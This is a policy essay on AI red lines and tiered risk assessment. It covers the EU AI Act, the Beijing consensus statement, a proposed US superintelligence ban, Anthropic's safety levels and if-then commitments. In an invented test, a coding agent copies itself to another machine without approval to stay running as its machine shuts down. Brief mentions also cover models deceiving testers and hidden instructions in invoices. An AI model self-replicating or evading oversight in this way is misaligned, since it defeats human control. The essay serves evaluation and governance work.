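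The ban on live biometric identification is different because it has exceptions. Police may use the technology where strictly necessary to search for missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, and must be satisfied that it is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, the police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. The rule therefore works much like a threshold, since whoever approves the use weighs the benefits of the forbidden practice case by case. But at least the police force that wants to use the technology doesn't make the decision.

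A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A general-purpose model that could score citizens is lawful as long as nobody sells or uses it for that purpose.

### Banned abilities and behaviours: the Beijing statement and the Global Call

In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their consensus statement lists five red lines, most of which concern the AI system itself.

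| Subject | What no AI system should do or be able to do | What the wording covers | A term left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication and improvement | "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | Ability | "assistance" |
| Power | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | Behaviour | "unduly" |
| Weapons | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" | Effect on users | "substantially" |
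| Cyberattacks | "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Ability | "serious" |
| Deception | "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" whether it would cross the other lines | Ability | "consistently" |

Whether a red line forbids an ability or a behaviour affects which systems cross it. The fourth line forbids an ability, so a system that could run a ruinous cyberattack crosses it even if it never does so. A system that could gather power but doesn't is within the second line, which forbids only the behaviour. The tests for the other four lines depend on the line on deception, because a clean result means little if the system can mislead its testers.

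To enforce the lines, IDAIS wants governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, so that regulators know which systems to check. A country's access to global markets would depend on its rules passing an international audit. IDAIS also wants methods for testing systems against the lines to be ready before there is a meaningful risk of a system crossing them.

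The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which The Future Society helped launch, urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It leaves the choice of lines to them. Governments had announced no such agreement by early December 2026. In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). President Xi made a state visit to Washington that same week. Senator Bernie Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits that included a ban on superintelligence, and Representative Ro Khanna called for a deal with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

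### A banned kind of system: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

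The sponsors' earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A system exactly as good as a person would be illegal under that wording, but not under a definition that requires it to be better. Under either wording, the scope of the ban depends heavily on whether "human" means a typical person or the best expert in each field.

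The pause would cover systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, the figure the EU uses to presume systemic risk. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who break the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face "the corporate death penalty".

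The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of them, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also mentions helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

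Several of these traits resemble the Beijing lines, but the Beijing line on self-improvement makes an exception when humans approve and assist, and the quoted trait on AI research has no such exception. A model that speeds up research under close human supervision might therefore be acceptable under the Beijing statement but illegal under the bill.

Sen. Bernie Sanders has unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it, but Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Lawmakers in Britain have a bill with a similar aim, Perrigo reported (*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

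### The case for forbidding

Part of the appeal of a red line is that people can know in advance what they must not do. For example, the EU bans building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, and an engineer can tell whether a database was built that way without estimating how much harm it will cause. A prohibition loses most of this advantage if it relies on a vague word such as "unduly".

Red lines may also be easier for rivals to agree on. Two governments that want a common risk threshold must settle on a number, and the accident limits that Koessler and colleagues cited for Britain and Switzerland differed by a factor of 100,000. To set a red line, the governments only have to agree that some outcome is intolerable, even if they disagree about everything else, including how much AI is worth to them.

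The Beijing meeting gives this argument some support. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord, who attended, told of "remarkable agreement" on the lines, according to Silicon UK. The scientists presented them to senior Chinese officials on the second day, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Chinese institutions have since raised some of the same worries. In September 2026 TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a trend already under way. It wrote that the possibility of AI developing beyond human control "demands attention and vigilance", and named deception as a risk. These passages come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to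 superintelligence and has reason to look for such signals, but they clearly express concern. Zeng, Guan and colleagues in Beijing also regard clear red lines as crucial for preventing existential risks from AI.

But none of this is a government commitment. The scientists in Beijing did not have to answer to industry, armies or voters, and officials can be enthusiastic about a non-binding statement. The five lines were easy to agree on partly because the text left the difficult words undefined. The agreement shows that experts from rival countries have similar fears, which helps to start negotiations but settles little about their outcome.

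The argument about bargaining is stronger. A company that has spent billions on a model wants to release it, and the more capable the model, the more the release is worth. Under a threshold, the pressure to accept the remaining risk is therefore greatest for the models that most need scrutiny. A red line leaves nothing to trade off at that stage. Casar made a related point, saying that letting companies follow their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry". Some of the bargaining happens earlier, while legislators write the rule, as with the exceptions for police in Article 5. That is still an improvement, because they can write it before anyone has a finished product to defend.

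The remaining argument is that some harms cannot be undone. The Future Society calls some uses, abilities and behaviours of AI "globally unacceptable" because they pose large-scale, irreversible harms to society. With ordinary risks, a regulator can set a threshold and tighten it after something goes wrong, but that doesn't work if the first failure is permanent. A regulator might also approve every release of a very powerful model because each looks fairly safe by itself, even though the risk accumulates. If each release carried a 1 per cent chance of permanent catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one over 50 releases would be 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61 per cent.

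Scher and colleagues use this reasoning to defend a halt. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, since nuclear regulators impose strict measures for much smaller risks. They also admit that their treaty would forgo useful AI. Some of that loss would be irreversible too, for instance if people died of diseases that a more capable system could have cured. Under a red line, regulators don't have to estimate the risk of each model, but someone still has to make a rough estimate when deciding what to forbid. The argument is therefore most convincing for extinction or a permanent loss of human control, because the possible harm is far larger than the benefit lost by waiting. It hardly applies to social scoring, which a government could stop and compensate people for. The case against that practice rests on people's rights.

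### Objections and replies

Critics of red lines often object first to vague wording. According to Reason, the term "recursive self-improvement" appears once in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, without a definition. The phrase "could lead to" is worse, since almost any improvement in AI could lead to superintelligence eventually. Supporters can reply that many laws contain open words such as "reasonable", which courts and regulators then clarify. They can also say that company thresholds are no clearer, since they refer to "meaningful" and "significant" help without defining either word. But the bill's criminal penalties include prison and apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer would want to know what "greatly accelerate" means before a court decides, so criminal red lines need tighter drafting than voluntary thresholds.

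Another difficulty is that people may recognise the forbidden thing only after it has done damage. The Beijing line on cyberattacks refers to attacks that result in serious losses, and a regulator who waits for those losses is too late to prevent them. The bill's second definition of superintelligence is even harder to apply, because no safe experiment can confirm that a system could destroy humanity.

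A red line can instead be drawn earlier, at abilities that testers can find before they cause harm. The bill's precursor traits do this, but they also forbid systems that already exist. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason points out that both abilities are on the list of banned traits, so the bill would outlaw current frontier models by its sponsors' own account. It also cites METR's estimate from November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's help with research. Whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the ban also applies to a system that can "automate" it.

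A red line that covers existing systems may still be in the right place. Lawmakers have banned products already on sale before, and someone who thinks current models are too dangerous will want the rule to cover them. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The list is too broad if the sponsors want to keep some of today's frontier models in use. If they want to shut those models down, they should say so, because the bill's title mentions only superintelligence. In November Casar called a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. A narrower bill could be easier to pass, but its sponsors would have to define the term, which the present bill does not.

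A ban on superintelligence is harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count, because a developer can copy a model in minutes and no inspector can see from the outside what it can do. Scher and colleagues therefore turn the ban into limits on hardware and computing power. Their treaty would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Governments would track new AI chips from the factory and look for existing ones through intelligence work, records of power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because such methods could make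 the limit on computing power useless.

This is a serious answer, since frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. It also shows that a rule inspectors can check may be far from the rule people wanted. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Nobody considers either model superintelligent, but the treaty would forbid anyone to train another like them. Scher and colleagues accept such a broad ban because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They also say that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

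### Turning "no autonomous self-replication" into a test

The Beijing line on copying shows how much work remains after people agree on a principle. Suppose that a regulator wants to apply it to a coding agent, which is a model that can run programs and use other computers. Testers put the agent on an isolated network with a file containing its own weights, a second machine powerful enough to run them, and an account with money to rent more. They try three kinds of task:

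- they tell the agent to copy itself;
- they tell it to keep an online service running, and mention that its current machine will soon shut down;
- they give it ordinary programming work.

They run each task 100 times. In this invented example, the number of runs that reach each stage is as follows.

| Stage reached | Told to copy itself | Told to keep a service running | Given ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
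| Copies its weights to the second machine | 90 | 12 | 0 |
| Starts a working copy there | 60 | 4 | 0 |
| The copy makes another copy without help | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Whether the agent has crossed the line depends first on whether the rule requires an attempt. The Beijing wording covers what a system is "able" to do, so the agent fails because it copied itself when testers told it to, even if it would never do so unasked. If the rule forbids only the behaviour, those runs don't show a violation, because the testers gave permission. The regulator must then look at what the agent did in the other two settings.

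How the rule defines success matters just as much. If moving the file is enough, nearly any agent that can operate a computer has the forbidden ability once it has access to its weights. If the copy must run, the count for the instructed agent falls from 90 to 60, and if the copy must also reproduce, it falls to 8. The regulator also has to decide what counts as "itself". Many agents start helpers by calling the same model again on the developer's servers, without moving any weights. A rule that treats each helper as a copy would ban a common way of building software. The Beijing statement extends the red line to new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so the rule needs a cut-off for similarity, such as 90 per cent of the original's score on a fixed set of tests.

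When the agent is keeping a service running, whether it breaks the rule depends on what counts as human permission. Nobody told it to copy itself, but somebody gave it a goal, access to a second machine and a reason to move. If a general instruction counts as approval, none of the 12 copies broke the rule. If a named person must approve each copy, all 12 did, or only four if the rule covers only copies that run.

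The Beijing text asks for human "assistance" as well as approval. A developer could guarantee this by encrypting the weights and having a member of staff hold the key. The model would still have the skill to copy itself, but the deployed system couldn't do so alone. If the rule applies to the deployed system, this safeguard is enough to comply, so the red line allows mitigation after all. A government that wants to exclude this must forbid the skill in the model itself. That would ban many capable coding models, since copying a large file and starting a program are everyday tasks.

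The agent never copied itself in 100 runs of ordinary work, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. An agent that copied itself at that rate would still have about a 5 per cent chance of producing 100 clean runs (0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs. If customers used the agent a million times a day, a rate of one in a million would still mean about one unauthorised copy each day. Even if the law bans self-copying outright, the regulator has to choose a rate that the test can rule out.

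One workable version would forbid developers from deploying an agent that starts a working copy of itself on any machine unless a named person has approved that copy. The agent in the example breaks this rule because it started four copies without such approval while keeping the service running. If the regulator accepts general instructions as approval, the agent is legal. If the rule says "can start" instead of "starts", the 60 copies that the testers asked for are enough to ban the agent, because they show that it can copy itself.

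## Tiered assessments that scale duties to the risk

A tiered assessment avoids an all-or-nothing result. If an agent copies itself without permission in four runs out of 100, its developer might have to monitor it more closely. If it does so in 60 runs, the developer might have to keep it on machines without internet access. Someone still has to decide which level the agent belongs to, but not whether it is intolerable.

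### The procedure, step by step

A company that sells an AI agent for reading and paying invoices would first identify hazards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this search has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. The company might find that the agent could pay a batch of invoices twice, leak customers' bank details, or send money to the wrong account because a fraudster hid instructions in an invoice.

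Next, the company estimates how likely each event is in a given year and how much it would cost. It looks up each pair of estimates in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. In this invented matrix, each cell contains a tier from 1 to 4.

| Chance per year | Loss under $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | $10 million to $100 million | $100 million or more |
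|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1% to 10% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Under 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The three hazards then have these tiers. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the cost.

| Hazard | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double payments | 1.1% | $11 million | $121,000 | 3 |
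| Hidden instructions | 9% | $90 million | $8.1 million | 3 |
| Leaked bank details | 0.9% | $90 million | $810,000 | 2 |

The agent takes the tier of its worst hazard, which is Tier 3, so the company must meet that tier's duties. Suppose Tier 1 requires only a written record of the assessment, Tier 2 adds logging and a yearly test, and Tier 3 adds outside testers and a person who approves large payments. Tier 4 forbids release until changes to the system bring it into a lower tier.

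The company has to repeat the procedure when something important changes. If it lets the agent handle payments ten times as large, a successful fraud might cost $900 million, and the agent moves to Tier 4. A fraud against a competitor's agent would be a reason to raise the estimated likelihood. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends classifying a frontier model at set points. The first is before training, when the developer can only predict what the model will be able to do, and the last ones are after release.

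### What a risk matrix hides

Double payments and hidden instructions are in the same cell and carry the same duties, although the expected loss from hidden instructions is 67 times as large. Each band in that part of the matrix covers a tenfold range, so two risks in opposite corners of a cell can differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss. The matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. A leak has nearly seven times the expected loss of double payments but is a tier lower.

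Suppose the company also sells a version of the agent that reads invoices but cannot pay them. The only remaining risk is a leak, so this version is in Tier 2. If an analyst then raises the estimated chance of a leak from 0.9 to 1.1 per cent, the expected loss rises by about a fifth, to $990,000, and the system moves to Tier 3. The company must now hire outside testers because of a change of 0.2 percentage points, although nobody can estimate the chance of a leak that precisely.

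A company can also lower a danger's tier by describing it differently. If it divides hidden instructions into ten kinds of fraud, each with a 0.9 per cent chance, all ten are in Tier 2, but the total expected loss is still $8.1 million.

For frontier AI, the last column is the most troubling because it has no upper limit. At a probability of 1 per cent a year, a loss of $100 million and a loss of $1 trillion are in the same cell, though the expected annual losses are $1 million and $10 billion.

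An assessor can avoid most of these errors by keeping the numerical estimates. Splitting a hazard doesn't change its tier if the assessor adds up the expected losses before assigning one. When an estimate is uncertain, using its upper end puts the hazard in the stricter tier. Expected loss is still an incomplete guide, since a certain loss of $1 million has the same expected value as a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion. Many people would want stricter duties for the second because a $1 trillion loss would be much harder to recover from. A matrix can reflect that preference only if it has enough columns for very large losses.

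### Classes of use in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, companies don't have to do most of this calculation, because legislators judged whole categories of use in advance. The top class contains the practices that Article 5 bans. The next class, high risk, covers AI in products that already need an independent safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices and lifts. It also covers listed uses in eight areas, including education, hiring, critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. A third class carries transparency duties. For example, chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Most other systems have few or no duties under the Act.

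The same language model can therefore fall into different risk classes. If a recruitment firm sells a system that uses the model to rank job applicants, the system is high-risk. The firm must manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that a person can oversee it. A shop that uses the model to write product descriptions has none of these duties. A business that repurposes an existing system to rank applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties.

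Under the 2024 text of the Act, duties on the listed uses were to start on 2 August 2026 and duties on products on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, because the technical standards that companies need were late.

Classifying by use makes many cases easy, since a firm usually knows whether it is selling a recruitment tool. But a system in a listed area is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. The provider makes this judgement and must document it. Systems that profile people can't use the exemption. A tool that sorts job applications by date probably qualifies, but one that summarises them is harder to classify, since a recruiter who reads only the summaries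 may reject people because of what the tool left out.

Such doubts are common. In 2023 researchers at the appliedAI Institute in Munich tried to classify 106 business systems under a draft of the Act. They rated 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as lower-risk, but could not decide about the remaining 40 per cent. The final text is clearer in places, but it also added the exemption.

The Act deals with general-purpose models separately because they have no single use to classify. It presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if the compute used to train it exceeds a set threshold.

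### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires most federal departments to complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions about people. Some questions concern risk, such as whether a decision's effects are reversible. Others concern mitigation, such as whether the department consulted experts or tested its data for bias. The tool adds up the risk points and expresses the total as a percentage of the maximum.

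| Score | Level | Expected effect of the decisions | Some of the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | Little or none; reversible and brief | A plain explanation of how the system works |
| 26–50% | II | Moderate; probably reversible | Peer review; the system may still decide alone |
| 51–75% | III | High; difficult to reverse | A person makes the final decision; the head of the department approves the system |
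| 76–100% | IV | Very high; irreversible | More extensive peer review; the Treasury Board approves the system |

If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for mitigation, the tool reduces the risk score by 15 per cent. Suppose a system for deciding benefit claims has a risk score of 58 per cent. With 80 per cent of the mitigation points, the score falls to 0.85 × 58 = 49.3 per cent, which puts the system in Level II. With 79 per cent, the score stays at 58 per cent and the system is in Level III, where a person must make the final decision on each claim. One more favourable answer about mitigation can therefore remove that requirement.

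Another weakness of adding up points is that reassuring answers about data and design can offset a severe effect on someone's life. The company in the invoice example multiplied likelihood by severity instead, so a huge loss mattered even if everything else about the agent looked good.

The department that wants the system also answers the questions, but it must publish the results, so anyone who disagrees with the level can look for the answer that produced it. It must also update its answers when it changes what the system does. These are advantages over a company's internal judgement, where outsiders may see only the conclusion.

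### Tiers that developers write for themselves

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter covers models that pose systemic risk. A developer that signs this chapter defines its own tiers for each systemic risk, based on the model's capabilities and, optionally, on other measures such as the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model's current one, so the developer has to describe the next level of danger before the model reaches it.

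The developer must also set acceptance criteria for using the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, summarises this part of the Code as a demand for "clear and measurable thresholds". Signatories must justify the thresholds and add safety margins for uncertainty and for mitigations that might fail. For example, a developer might consider a model dangerous if it helps 40 per cent of novices finish a difficult laboratory task. If the developer's test could understate that figure by ten percentage points, it should set the threshold at 30 per cent or lower.

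Signatories to the Code promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, so each developer decides when it must stop. Companies also vary in how far they assess internal use. OpenAI, for example, applies its own systemic risk assessments to covered models it has deployed externally, but to internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets round oversight.

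The Future of Life Institute compared the Code's demands with company frameworks from late 2025 and found that few of the tiers were measurable. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta described their tiers mainly in words and did not clearly link them to particular test results. xAI set numerical targets for its models, which were to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. But xAI did not link these numbers to any specific threat or say which safeguards a failure would trigger.

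If a model answers 5 per cent of restricted questions and a user asks the same question in 14 different ways, the chance of at least one answer is about 51 per cent (1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>), assuming the attempts are independent. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the answer would let the user do, which the percentage doesn't measure.

METR (2025) wrote a sample framework, based mainly on the Code, that any company may copy. It includes a section on risk tiers. METR warned that it did not believe the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels. A developer can therefore include every required part of a tiered assessment and still accept too much risk.

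### Why Anthropic stopped writing future safety levels

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on biosafety levels, were the first well-known tiers of this kind. At biosafety level 1, researchers can handle harmless microbes on an open bench. At level 4, they wear sealed suits or use sealed cabinets to handle viruses such as Ebola.

Anthropic's 2023 policy copied this structure. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous capabilities. ASL-3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, and it required Anthropic to protect their weights more strongly and make the deployed versions much harder to misuse. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 later.

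Defining safeguards in advance turned out to be difficult. According to the Future of Life Institute, the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy had capability thresholds that would trigger ASL-4 safeguards, but Anthropic had not yet defined those safeguards. The analogy with biosafety fails here because the experts who wrote the rules for Ebola knew how the virus spread and which barriers stopped it, while Anthropic was trying to list the right controls for models that nobody had built.

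Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about the tests that will show whether a model has passed a threshold, or about the mitigations the model will need. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, which it can describe because they are already in place. They include classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges), access controls, and rewards for people who find weaknesses. For more dangerous models, Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, much like the safety cases that British nuclear operators submit.

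The recommendations still rise in steps, because the argument has to cover stronger and stronger adversaries:

- If a model can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer must show that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe with it.
- If it can replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind, the argument must also cover well-funded groups.
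- If it can automate the work of large research teams, the argument must cover teams backed by the most powerful states, and the developer's own staff, including its chief executive.

A separate step concerns models that might themselves carry out sabotage, and there the model is the adversary.

Anthropic still defines fairly precisely when a step begins. For example, a model reaches the step for automated research if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of the automation. If a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grows ninefold in a year, twice the rate would mean growing about 81-fold, or two years' growth in one.

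An auditor can check a fixed list of controls item by item. But if the list was based on wrong guesses about the risks, a company can complete it and remain exposed to an attack that nobody foresaw. Arguments can adapt to new evidence, but somebody must judge whether they are good enough. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about this, and thinks that third parties would ideally decide which arguments are adequate. It also treats the recommendations as goals for the whole industry and does not promise to follow them unilaterally. Dropping the fixed lists was reasonable given how little anyone knew about future models. But without an outside judge, the new approach leaves Anthropic with more freedom than a completed definition of ASL-4 would have.

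### Proposals for a common scale

When every company defines its own tiers, nobody can add up the risks across companies. "High" at OpenAI and "High" at Meta are different levels, yet the public bears the risk from both companies at once. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss a shared standard. In the memo that followed, Caputo and colleagues propose tiers based on expected harm, perhaps named "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". Some mitigations would be required for every system in a tier, and others would move a system into a lower tier. A developer should not deploy a system if no mitigation can make its risk acceptable.

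In the memo's example, an 85 per cent chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1 per cent chance of a serious harm might both be acceptable, while chances of 95 per cent and 5 per cent might both be unacceptable. These figures depend on an unstated assumption about how much worse the serious harm is. If the insignificant harm counts as 1 and the serious harm as *H*, a single limit on expected harm that separates the acceptable cases from the unacceptable ones must lie between 0.85 and 0.95, and also between 0.01*H* and 0.05*H*. This is possible only if *H* is between 17 and 95. For a harm a million times as bad as the insignificant one, the same limit would allow a chance of only about one in a million. A shared scale would make such assumptions explicit, so that people could argue about them.

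Caputo and colleagues want numbers wherever the evidence can support them, and they consider cybersecurity a good place to start. Organisations already report many attacks, which gives analysts a baseline. AI will also probably exploit weak systems before it can break into strong ones, so the smaller incidents will help analysts predict the larger ones. For some other dangers, such as a loss of human control, the possible outcomes vary so much that an estimate may be nearly useless. For these, they recommend tiers based on scenarios, with the full scenario defining the top tier and partial versions defining lower ones. If even this is impossible, the tiers would have to be based on capabilities.

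This order of preference is sensible, but it loses part of the benefit of a common scale, because a developer can add together the expected losses from two kinds of cyberattack but can't add them to "partial loss of control". The memo also leaves open who should decide how much risk society accepts.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned US proposal, would have federal agencies jointly define hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The work would fall to the standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access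 to facilities and models, and check the safeguards while a model was still being built.

The proposal bases its scale on biosafety levels and the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities. The nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a facility holds and how far the effects of an accident could reach. An inspector can measure the material, but AI has no comparable quantity. Six months may be enough for agencies to agree on verbal descriptions, because companies have already written many of them, but it is probably too short to develop the kind of numerical scale that Caputo and colleagues want.

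A scale based on words would still have some value. Two companies with similar models would at least have to use the same descriptions, and an examiner who had seen both could notice if one had chosen a suspiciously low level.

### Whether proportionality is worth the disputes

The main advantage of tiers is that they focus effort on the systems that need it most. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI systems, of which 50 are dangerous, and a thorough audit costs $200,000. Auditing only the dangerous systems would cost $10 million instead of $200 million. Tiers also give developers a reason to make a system safer, because a lower tier means lighter duties. A government can also introduce tiers before it knows what it wants to forbid.

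The savings depend on correct classification. If the assessors put 10 per cent of the dangerous systems in a tier that is too low, five dangerous systems escape the audit. If that tier requires logging and incident reports, the regulator may discover the mistake while the damage is small. Even the lowest tier should therefore require enough reporting to reveal a system that does not belong there. Reporting offers much weaker protection against a model whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

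Some mistakes will also be deliberate, or at least convenient for whoever makes them. A boundary between tiers creates an incentive to stay just below it, and most of these designs let the interested party judge first which tier applies.

| Design | Who assigns the tier | What the top tier means |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Legislators classify uses; providers apply the classes to their own systems | The practice is illegal |
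| Canada's assessment | The department that wants the system | The Treasury Board must approve |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Work stops if the developer judges the risk unacceptable |
| Anthropic's 2026 recommendations | The developer, ideally with outside judges | The developer must make a very strong argument for safety |
| Oxford proposal | Left open | No deployment if mitigation fails |
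| US proposal | Federal agencies define the levels; federal examiners check the safeguards | The strongest safeguards; no stated ban |

The one good reason for self-assessment is that developers know their own systems best. That reason is weaker for information about likely attackers and their targets, some of which Caputo and colleagues want government AI institutes to supply. Under the EU AI Act, authorities can overrule a provider that wrongly classified its system as low-risk, and can fine it if it did so to avoid its duties. These powers deter cheating, but authorities can use them only after noticing the misclassified system among the many that providers have classified as low-risk. Examiners embedded in companies would notice sooner, but they are expensive, so they make sense only for the few companies at the frontier.

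The problem in the last column of the table remains even with outside assessment. Unless some tier forbids release, a developer with a more dangerous system only has to add more safeguards, and may then release the system even if they are not enough. In the invoice example, Tier 4 kept the agent off the market until the company had reduced the risk. If Tier 4 had required only more testers, the company could have hired them and released an agent that exposed its customers to a $900 million fraud. The US proposal would have this gap unless its highest level barred release until the examiners were satisfied with the safeguards. Such a rule would make that level's boundary a strict threshold.

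## The parts of an if-then commitment

An if-then commitment is a strict threshold that someone has promised or is legally bound to obey. A company has to name a capability and the mitigations it requires, and also decide how to test for the capability, how early to act, who reads the results and who may change the rule. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early description of the idea, divided such a policy into limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Splitting these into nine parts makes it easier to see what goes wrong when one is missing.

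### The weapons adviser

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. (He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.)

The threat model, an account of how a capability would lead to harm, starts from the fact that few people have the skill to cause that harm. Karnofsky cites congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public. Hardly any of them want to hurt anyone. If one person in a million does, the expected number of attackers among those 30,000 is 0.03. If a model gave the same skill to 300 million people, the expected number would be 300.

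Researchers can test part of this threat model before a dangerous model exists. They give one group of novices a chat channel to a human expert, standing in for a future AI, and compare them with a group without one. If the expert can't talk novices through the work, a model that is only as good as the expert probably can't either. The threat model also depends on safeguards elsewhere in society. For instance, tight controls on synthetic DNA might make some weapons infeasible even for people with good advice.

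The tripwire is advice that gives a malicious actor a "substantial chance" of a catastrophic attack. Karnofsky's notes describe the actor as someone who probably has a college education but no deep expertise in the field, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A substantial chance might be anything above 10 per cent. He leaves the meaning of "catastrophic" open but gives COVID-19, which caused an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point.

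Researchers can use these numbers to design a test. If 29 such novices attempted a harmless task of equal difficulty with the model's help and all failed, a true success rate of 10 per cent would be unlikely (0.9<sup>29</sup> is about 0.05). Giving each novice the full budget would cost $1.45 million.

But 10 per cent is a high threshold for a catastrophe. If 100 people a year attempted an attack, a model that gave each of them a 9 per cent chance of success would not reach the tripwire, yet it would lead to about nine successful attacks a year. A commitment that uses this figure needs a large buffer.

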